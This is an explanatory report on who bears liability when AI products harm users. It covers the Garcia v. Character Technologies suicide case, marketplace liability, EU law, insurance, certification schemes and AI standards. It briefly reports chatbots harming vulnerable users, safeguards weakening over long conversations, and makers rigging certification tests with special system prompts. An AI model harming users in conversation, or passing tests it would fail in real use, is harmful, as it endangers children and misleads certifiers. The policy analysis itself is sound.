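American courts apply the component-parts doctrine to companies that supply parts. A supplier is liable if its part was defective and the defect caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and that integration made the product defective. For example, a battery maker is liable if its defective cells overheat and cause harm, but usually not if a scooter company wires good cells badly.

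Megan Garcia's lawsuit tested this rule on AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion app. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, the founders' former employer, which they later rejoined.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed after the defendants asked it to dismiss the case. The court had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true.

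Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. The court treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The court was also "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

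The court found Garcia's allegations sufficient for her component claim against Google to continue. She alleged that Google had built the original model, contributed intellectual property to the app, and supplied cloud computing without which the app could not have existed. Merely publishing research that Character Technologies later used would not have made Google a component maker. The court contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat maker that had worked with a carmaker on a seat's design. An earlier court had not considered that work substantial participation.

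A Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google did not "create, design, or manage" the Character.AI app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

With the homework tutor, the model provider clearly supplied a component, but it sold the firm the same API it sold everyone else and took no part in designing the tutor. The parents of a child hurt by the tutor would therefore probably have to show that the model itself was defective, which would be hard if its answer was suitable for an adult. A defect might be easier to show with Kumma, the talking bear, because OpenAI had acknowledged that its model's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

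The court also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires proof of actual knowledge and substantial help. Her evidence of knowledge included warnings by Google's researchers about the dangers of its chatbots. This gives companies a reason not to study their models' risks, since the findings may become evidence for future plaintiffs. Component liability is better in this respect because it doesn't depend on what the supplier knew.

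### How the case ended

In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026, ABC 17 News reports. The terms were not available, so outsiders can't tell how much Google paid, if anything. No jury decided whether Google had supplied a defective component.

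Later cases have not settled the question either. In *Gavalas*, filed in March 2026, a father sued Google over his son's suicide. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims. Courts in California are handling a group of suits against OpenAI together. According to the National Law Review, the family of a victim of a 2025 university shooting has also accused OpenAI of negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it.

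Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes *Garcia* as part of a wider trend in which courts look at how software is designed instead of exempting it as a service. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. Many of the new cases concern a company's own chatbot, so they won't decide when a provider must pay for harm caused by a small integrator's product.

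Character Technologies, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court filings that attribute the bankruptcy to high costs as well as "potential litigation related liabilities". By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month.

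In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.ai said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, the buyer gets the app, and people with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the proceeds. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a winning bidder for the app, at just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, the app will carry on under its new owner, but injured users who haven't settled may have to share what remains with lenders and suppliers, some of whom may be paid first.

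### Who pays under the contract?

Model providers try to pass this risk back to their customers through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for example, required customers to indemnify it against claims arising from their applications. OpenAI promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but made no similar promise about injuries.

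An indemnity doesn't stop a victim from suing the provider, because the victim never signed it. Suppose the parents of the girl in the tutor example win $10 million from the provider. The provider can demand the full amount from the tutor firm, but the firm has only $200,000, so the provider still loses at least $9.8 million. A provider that expects such claims has reason to check its poorest customers, however broad its indemnity.

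The clause is harsher on the firm, which could lose everything over a fault that came largely from the model and would have little chance of recovering the money. The same 2023 terms generally limited OpenAI's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, which is $1,200 for a tutor that spends $100 a month on the API.

### Suing Amazon over other companies' goods

American courts have spent more time on whether a marketplace must pay for injuries caused by its sellers' goods. Victims often sued Amazon because they couldn't find the seller or get it to appear in court.

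Heather Oberdorf lost sight in one eye when a dog collar broke and the retractable leash sprang back at her. She had bought the collar on Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang, which neither she nor Amazon could later find. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable under Pennsylvania law, even though The Furry Gang, not Amazon, had shipped the collar. The full court then set the ruling aside to rehear the case and asked Pennsylvania's supreme court for guidance, but the parties settled in 2020 before the state court answered.

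Angela Bolger suffered severe burns when a replacement laptop battery exploded. The seller, based in Hong Kong, never appeared in court. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. The following year another California court extended this reasoning to Kisha Loomis, who was burned when a hoverboard caught fire. It held that Amazon could be liable even though the seller had shipped the hoverboard directly and Amazon had never handled it.

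The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, in a case about a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped that product too, but the court ruled that the company was not a seller because it had never owned the remote.

The courts differed mainly over what makes a company a seller. Texas has a statute that defines the word, and its supreme court read the definition as requiring ownership. California's judges developed their own doctrine, so they could consider the purpose of strict liability and ask whether Amazon could spread the cost of injuries, compensate victims who had no one else to sue, and press sellers to improve safety. This comes close to asking who is the least-cost avoider.

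In September 2021, Amazon began offering to pay valid injury and property claims of up to $1,000 itself and requiring sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month to carry liability insurance. The California rulings may have contributed to these changes, but the US product safety commission had also sued Amazon that July. The rulings don't seem to have made Amazon test unfamiliar products before selling them. Five years later, it removed unsafe AI toys only after outsiders had tested them.

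An app store's role resembles Amazon's in the Loomis case, since the store takes payment for something it never owns or handles. But a court would first have to accept that an app can be a product.

### Europe's new liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly makes software a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Courts may have to decide which rules apply to a chatbot that has been running since 2025 and changes every month.

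Under the directive, the tutor firm is the manufacturer, and the model provider is probably a component manufacturer. If a defect in the model makes the tutor defective, both companies are liable and the family can claim the full amount from either, so it can turn to the provider if the tutor firm cannot pay. But the provider can avoid liability by showing that the tutor's design caused the defect, so a bad system prompt could leave the family with only the small firm to sue.

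A family could also have only the firm to claim against if the firm used a free open-source model. The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but not a firm that builds such software into a paid product.

Marketplaces face narrower liability. An online platform may have to pay if an average customer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by identifying a responsible company within a month of the victim's request. Apple should be able to do this easily because it knows who developed the tutor. Companies that store and ship goods have fewer ways to avoid liability, because they can be liable when a foreign manufacturer has no importer or authorised representative in the EU.

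The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once a family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the family shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules would greatly help parents who can't see the tutor's logs or inspect the model.

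When a small firm sells software to a manufacturer that builds it into a larger product, one clause lets the manufacturer agree to waive its right to recover compensation from the firm. The victim can still sue the firm. The clause would help the tutor firm if it sold its software to a large toymaker willing to sign such a waiver, but it doesn't protect the firm from having to indemnify its model provider.

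The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not a poor exam result. It may not cover every dangerous answer either, because EU law distinguishes a product from the information it carries. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled on a case in which a reader was injured after a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider may argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's advice. Families can reply that a chatbot's answers result from how a company designed its software, an argument similar to the distinction the Florida court drew in *Garcia*.

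National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a country is late, a family there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Governments may set up funds to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, but the directive doesn't require them to.

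### Can insurance fill the gap?

Liability insurance would give victims a solvent insurer to claim from, but small firms have little reason to buy enough of it. Full cover for the tutor's 1% risk of a $10 million harm would cost about $100,000 a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The firm can lose only $200,000 of its own, so 98% of that $100,000 would cover losses the firm would not otherwise bear.

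Some insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies. A small firm can easily have a gap in its cover without noticing, because technology companies' policies often exclude bodily injury and general business policies may now exclude AI.

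Specialist AI insurance exists, but much of it covers losses other than injuries. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. Such a policy could help a business whose chatbot gives bad quotes, but it wouldn't necessarily compensate an injured child. Another newcomer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties its insurance to a certificate.

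Insurers typically ask a firm which models it uses and for what, who checks the output, how it tests the product, and what it promises in its contracts. A three-person firm may never have written down the answers, so applying for insurance could be the first time it reviews its product's safety.

The economic case for compulsory insurance depends on insurers being able to check a firm's precautions. Suppose the law requires $10 million of cover, and testing costs the firm $50,000 but cuts the fair premium from $100,000 to $20,000. If the insurer can verify the tests, the firm spends $50,000 to save $80,000. If it can't, the premium stays the same and the firm saves nothing by testing. Shavell warns that such a firm might take even less care than an uninsured one, because it no longer risks its own assets.

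An insurer can monitor a chatbot more easily than it can monitor how a company trains its staff. For example, it could test a tutoring chatbot every month with automated conversations and raise the premium if the answers got worse.

The size of the policy matters too. With a $1 million policy, the firm and its insurer together could lose at most $1.2 million. The precaution would then reduce their combined expected loss by $9,600, still far less than its cost. A modest insurance requirement might help pay medical bills without making the tutor any safer.

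Requiring a minimum level of assets would be a blunter rule. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell notes that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets that ought to be in business. If the tutor's real risk were 0.01% instead of 1%, the firm could probably afford full insurance cover, at about $1,000 a year, but it could never show that it had $10 million in the bank.

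Compulsory insurance would act as a ban if no insurer offered it. A government could begin with products for young children, where the risk is easiest to explain, and set the required amount of coverage only after insurers start quoting prices. App stores and model providers could also ask for proof of insurance, as Amazon does with larger sellers.

### Slow courts, small harms and nervous providers

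AI products change faster than courts resolve lawsuits. Oberdorf's accident happened in January 2015, and her case ended more than five years later without a final ruling. Garcia settled in about fifteen months, which is quick for a lawsuit, but a chatbot can change models several times in that period. However, a company may respond long before a judgment. In November 2025, with Garcia's case still pending, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though the lawsuits weren't the only reason, since regulators were also putting pressure on the company.

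Many harms are also too small or too hard to trace for anyone to sue. If the tutor teaches 500 children a wrong method for dividing fractions, each family loses perhaps a few hours of revision. Class actions and fixed damages, such as the $1,000 per violation in California's companion-chatbot law, make some small claims worth bringing, but they don't help parents who never learn what went wrong. Liability works better for serious injuries with a clear record than for gradual damage to a child's education.

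Making providers liable could also drive them away from small customers. The tutoring firm pays its provider about $1,200 a year. Even a 0.01% annual chance of a $10 million judgment would cost the provider $1,000 a year on average, most of that income. The provider might raise its prices sharply or refuse children's products altogether, and some firms would then turn to open-weight models that no provider monitors.

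Holding a provider strictly liable for every product built on its model would therefore probably go too far. The component-parts doctrine is narrower, since it makes a provider liable for harm caused by faults in its own model or by integration work it substantially took part in. A legislature could add a negligence duty to ask what each product is for and to act on credible warnings. A provider that met this duty would not have to pay for a mistake in the teacher's system prompt, so it would have less reason to turn her away.

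## Do certification marks separate safe products from unsafe ones?

A model provider would have less reason to turn away the maths teacher's firm if somebody else had already tested her AI tutor. A certification mark could spare others from repeating the tests. A store could accept the mark instead of running its own tests, an insurer could lower the firm's premium, and a parent could look for the mark before paying.

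For a certification mark to separate safe products from unsafe ones, its tests have to cover the danger that buyers care about. The mark must also be harder to get for bad products than for good ones, or every product will have it. Someone has to keep checking products after they receive the mark, and buyers have to know what it covers. "Certified secure" on a talking bear's box may mean only that strangers can't easily hack the bear, while a parent thinks it also covers what the bear says.

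### Two marks on one charger

A phone charger may carry both a UL mark and a CE mark, which mean quite different things.

To get the UL mark, a manufacturer sends samples to UL Solutions, whose engineers test them against a safety standard. If the samples pass, inspectors visit the factory, usually unannounced and often several times a year, to check that it still makes the product the engineers tested. American law doesn't require the mark on most consumer products, but many retailers do.

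The CE mark is compulsory in the EU for many types of product, including toys and electronics. For most of them, the maker can test the product itself, sign a declaration that it complies with the law, and print the mark without any official seeing the product first. The EU requires an outside body to assess the product mainly for riskier goods, such as many medical devices, or where no recognised standard covers the product.

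The CE system is cheap for small firms, and it gives authorities a signed document they can use as evidence against the maker. But a careless maker can sign it as easily as a careful one, which may help explain why so many toys and chargers fail when consumer groups test them. The AI Act extends the same system to software. If the tutor had a version that marked exams for schools, that version would need a CE mark, and the firm would award the mark itself.

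Outside approval can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse held a CE certificate from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland while it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The auditors announced their visits in advance, so staff had time to hide the evidence.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is an American government label for products that use less energy than comparable ones. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether it could get the label for products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before they had any approved products.

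The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved an alarm clock that ran on petrol and was the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because an automated system handled the application and the efficiency figures looked plausible. The website for an approved air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

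Both rejected products, a ventilating fan and a light bulb, belonged to categories that needed approval from a designated outside body. Officials contacted the laboratory that had supposedly tested the fan and learned that it had not. The air cleaner also needed outside proof that it met a limit on ozone, in the form of a UL file number. The investigators left that line blank, and officials asked about it but accepted an emailed assurance. The requirement for an outside test stopped a fake product only when someone contacted the tester.

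The investigation covered only the approval stage, so it doesn't show how many real Energy Star fridges wasted electricity. Officials also relied on tests of products already on sale, and on manufacturers testing their rivals' products and reporting any that failed. But real companies contacted two of the fake firms hoping to place orders, which shows that buyers trusted the label.

The Environmental Protection Agency, which now runs the label, changed the system within a year or so. ENERGY STAR's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation* dates the end of self-certification to 2010. Since 2011, a product can carry the label only after a recognised laboratory has tested it and a separate certification body has reviewed the results. The certification bodies also retest products afterwards, including ones that somebody has challenged. Underwriters Laboratories (2011), as UL then called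 itself, told manufacturers that this retesting would cover 10% of certified products each year, normally in outside laboratories.

Testing a 10% sample would work less well for chatbots than for fridges, but the challenge tests would work very well. A rival tutoring company could subscribe to the maths teacher's app for a few dollars, hold long conversations with it and send the worst answers to the certifier.

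Chatbots also make it easier for manufacturers to cheat on certification tests. GAO cites findings that manufacturers could use a product's computer controls to manipulate its energy test. A toymaker could manipulate a safety test by giving the certifier's account a stricter system prompt than everyone else's. The certifier should buy the toy anonymously from a shop, as PIRG did, and never accept a sample or a special login from the toymaker.

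### The privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. The data covered about half a million popular sites and came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware.

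By these measures, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

The seal probably attracted worse sites rather than making any site worse. This is adverse selection, which happens when a deal attracts the people it ought to keep out. An unknown site that plans to sell its customers' email addresses gains a lot from a seal, while a famous shop gains little because customers already trust it. If the certifier hardly checks, the unknown site will be more eager to pay.

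Suppose there are 1,000 homework apps, 900 careful and 100 careless. A new safety seal appeals to 10% of the careful firms and 30% of the careless ones. The result depends on whether the certifier hands the seal to anyone who pays or runs a test that every careful app passes and 90% of careless ones fail:

| | Careful apps | Careless apps | Share that are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real test: with the seal | 90 | 30 | 25% |
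| No real test: without it | 810 | 70 | 8% |
| Good test: with the seal | 90 | 3 | 3% |
| Good test: without it | 810 | 97 | 11% |

A seal helps buyers only if good products get it at a higher rate than bad ones. If a seal is granted without a real test, a parent who looks for it is three times as likely to end up with a careless app as one who avoids it.

TRUSTe rejected this conclusion when an early version of the study came out, replying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every site that did had to change something first (TRUSTe, 2006). That may be true, because the seal's rules covered privacy and didn't restrict junk mail or spyware as SiteAdvisor's tests did. Some of the sites Edelman counted as untrustworthy could have met TRUSTe's rules in full. But a shopper who saw the word "trust" on a sign-up form would hardly have expected the 485 emails a week that one certified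 site's form produced.

TRUSTe also did little to check sites after awarding the seal. It revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. Of 3,416 complaints since January 2003, it found none that required a member to change anything. Members paid it up to $7,999 a year, so each refusal or expulsion cost it income. Its membership slowly became less trustworthy. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 later counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. The early members gave the seal a good reputation, and later ones could profit from it until the public noticed the decline.

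The Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, a stricter and much smaller rival, did better. It involved a detailed review of each applicant, and only three of the 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few sites that could be luck. The scheme had a backlog, had issued just 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving the public. TRUSTe had claimed to recheck every member each year but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It settled for $200,000. Certified children's apps leaked data about as often as uncertified ones, which suggests that the problem wasn't confined to TRUSTe.

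### What changes when the inspector has a different paymaster

UL Solutions, most financial auditors and nearly everyone who certifies AI products are paid by the companies they judge, as TRUSTe was. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens without that arrangement.

Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly split 473 factories into two groups (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). One group continued under the existing system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and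 in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution, which suggests that the false reports had been protecting them from the regulator.

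The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the lottery, the central fund or the repeat measurements would achieve alone. Factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could shut them down. Losing a voluntary mark is a weaker threat unless a store or provider then refuses the product.

The method would be easy to apply to chatbots. A marketplace could charge every maker of a children's chatbot the same testing fee, pick a tester at random from an approved list, and have a second tester repeat one test in ten. Neither the maths teacher nor her competitors could then shop around for a lenient tester. The marketplace would also learn which testers' results a second tester could not reproduce.

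### Security labels for connected devices

Singapore has one of the longest-running security labels for smart devices, which gives products one to four stars. For one or two stars, the developer mostly declares that the product meets the requirements, such as not using the same default password on every device. Three and four stars involve outside laboratories, and for four stars the testers try to break into the device.

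Companies have applied for labels for more than 1,000 products under Singapore's scheme since 2020, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026). The scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need at least one star. Singapore plans to raise that minimum to two stars by 2027 because attackers often use routers to reach the other devices in a home, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026). A government can start with an easy voluntary label and tighten the requirements for the riskiest products once manufacturers are used to it.

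Singapore has also persuaded other countries to accept its labels, which saves manufacturers from repeating tests. Since January 2026, a product with Singapore's label has counted as complying with Britain's device security law. Singapore also has agreements with Germany, South Korea and Japan. Under the South Korean agreement, a product with Korea's "Basic" label or better meets the requirements for three stars in Singapore (*Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany*). Finland was the first partner, but it ended its own label in July 2025.

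It is harder to tell whether the label makes anyone safer. According to an interview in Cybersecurity Magazine, Singapore tracks how many products are labelled, whether they move up to higher levels, and how many consumers know about the label. All of these figures can rise even if labelled cameras are no harder to hack than unlabelled ones.

The American equivalent, the US Cyber Trust Mark, has not yet appeared on any product. The government announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the rules in 2024. UL Solutions agreed to lead the work but withdrew in December 2025 during an FCC investigation into its ties to China, according to Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). The FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance in April 2026. *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026) reports that the FCC now hopes to see the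 label in shops by late 2027.

Much about the Cyber Trust Mark remains unsettled, including which security features a product will need and how laboratories will test them. The FCC has proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years. It is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and products marketed to children. It is taking comments until 23 December 2026 (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026).

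Talking toys could qualify for the Cyber Trust Mark. Laboratories will test a product's app and cloud services as well as the device, which is better than testing the hardware alone. But *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes a definition that excludes other companies' components that the manufacturer doesn't control. A talking bear could therefore earn the mark without any test of the outside model that writes its answers. Even if the model were tested, the mark concerns security, so a certified bear could still explain how to light a match.

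### Security reports for AI start-ups

Business customers ask young software companies for a SOC 2 report more often than for any other document. An accounting firm gives its opinion in the report on how the company protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of those protections on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If the tutor firm wanted to sell to schools, the report could reassure them about how it protects the pupils' conversations on its server, but it would not cover whether the tutor gives children good advice.

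The company chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. An audit can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, so some start-ups now sell software that collects the evidence and speeds up the work.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused one of them, Delve, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The whistleblower's post, *Delve*, published under the name deepdelver, includes purportedly leaked reports. It also alleges that the company hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures that nobody had put in place.

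Delve disputed the account. It said that it only supplies software, and that independent auditors reach their own conclusions and issue the reports. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

Even if unproven, the allegations point to a risk for honest small firms. IANS notes that if a certification is flawed, the companies that relied on it may face legal consequences. Suppose the maths teacher paid for a quick report in good faith and told schools that her security had passed an independent audit. If the audit had never happened, she would have made a false claim to her customers with no easy way of knowing it was false.

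### Certificates for AI products

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance start-up from the previous section. The certificate comes closer to testing what an AI product does. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, it has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An auditor reviews the company's procedures once a year. Testers also try the product itself at least every three months, looking for invented facts, successful attacks and unsafe use of tools, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files.

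Quarterly testing is far more frequent than the three-year renewal proposed for the Cyber Trust Mark, but a tutor could still run on a new model for up to three months before anyone tested it.

AIUC does not appear to publish a price. The process takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. If it took half of one founder's time for six weeks, a three-person firm would spend about 120 hours on it, plus any fees. Known holders include Cursor, a coding tool, and Fin, a customer-service agent, both from companies far larger than the tutor firm. Their buyers are mostly businesses, which can ask for the full audit report and have someone read it, whereas a parent would see only the badge.

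The tests also reflect those buyers' concerns. Their public descriptions don't include an hour-long conversation with a four-year-old, the situation in which Kumma failed.

AIUC has several roles that other industries usually keep separate. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies, while outside auditors collect evidence and write reports. Zack Korman, a critic of the scheme, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Credit-rating agencies are also paid by the companies they rate, and they gave inflated ratings to many investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

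AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money if a certified agent causes harm. TRUSTe never faced that risk. But the argument holds only for harms that lead to insurance claims, and many of a tutor's mistakes would be too small for anyone to file a claim.

UL Solutions now rates how openly companies document their AI models, and it has begun certifying products with AI built in. The transparency rating could help the tutor firm choose a model, but the firm could hardly earn one for the tutor, because it rents the model and can't document how the provider trained it. Other certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The main American accreditation body approved its first certifier for that standard only in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

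Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI products with and without any of these certificates. It would not be hard to do. Suppose uncertified products give a dangerous answer in 2% of test conversations and certified ones in 1%. About 2,300 conversations with each group, spread over many products, would usually be enough to detect the difference. Even at ten cents a conversation, running the models would cost less than $500.

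That comparison would show whether a certificate helps buyers pick safer products, which is all a parent needs to know. It would not show whether certification had made any product safer, since careful firms may be the ones that apply. To measure the effect of certification, researchers would have to run the same conversations with each product before its maker applied and again a few months after it was certified.

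## Can standards let a small firm reuse safety work done by others?

Before it sells the homework tutor, the maths teacher's firm has to decide which conversations to test, how many to run, and how many bad answers are too many. A technical standard could settle these questions for every firm. It could also let the firm rely on tests its model provider has already run and check only what it added. American electronics makers and online shops have worked this way for years. European standards bodies are writing standards for AI, but most are unfinished, and the first covers a firm's internal procedures rather than what its chatbot tells people.

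### How a European standard becomes evidence

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write a standard. An expert committee drafts it, national standards bodies collect public comments and vote, and the organisation publishes the result. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

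From then on, firms that follow the standard get what the European Commission calls a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A firm may use another method, but it then has to show the regulator that its method is good enough, which a three-person firm will rarely want to do.

The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, describes a quality management system for companies in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. EN 18286 appears to be the only AI standard so far that gives a presumption of conformity.

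Most of the other standards were still drafts in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government. The drafts cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality. The committee had finished a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. If the tutor firm sold a version that marked exams, it could use EN 18286 to organise its work, but it would have no official standard for deciding whether the marks were biased.

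The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that one dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Large American companies wanted Europe to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but other experts thought it did not fit the Act. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

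That October, the standards organisations asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the organisations also postponed new projects the Commission had not requested, and allowed a draft to skip its final vote if the vote after public comment was positive. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned these shortcuts could undermine consensus. Small firms could lose the most, since they have the least time to read drafts and object to them.

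### Who writes the standards

Nobody outside the committee can say exactly who its members work for. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Academics and think tanks made up 16% and civil society 9%. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

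The Commission's figures are very different. It cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may have classified consultants differently, because a consultant who advises companies can also call herself independent. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, and the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

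Neither count gives a share for small firms. An EU-funded association called Small Business Standards represents them. It leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, so small firms have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. But the association has to speak for bakeries and machine shops as well as AI start-ups. A large company can also join several national delegations and pay people to attend meetings for years, while the maths teacher would have to miss a week of work to attend one.

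On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The Commission had argued in February that draft standards have no legal effect and that publishing the committee's papers would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell the finished standards.

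### Could five people follow ISO/IEC 42001?

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard at the centre of that dispute, came out in December 2023. An organisation that follows it writes a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records, audits itself and reviews the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting the data a system uses and giving people a way to report concerns. A firm can leave out a control if it explains why in writing.

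A five-person firm could follow most of this. At four hours per control, the list would take 152 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Some of that time would be useful, because the firm would have to decide who reads complaints and what to do when its provider replaces the model. The internal audit is harder, since people should not audit their own work and almost everybody in a firm of five has worked on the product. Two small firms could audit each other. A certificate would take more effort, because outside auditors have to examine the firm and return every year.

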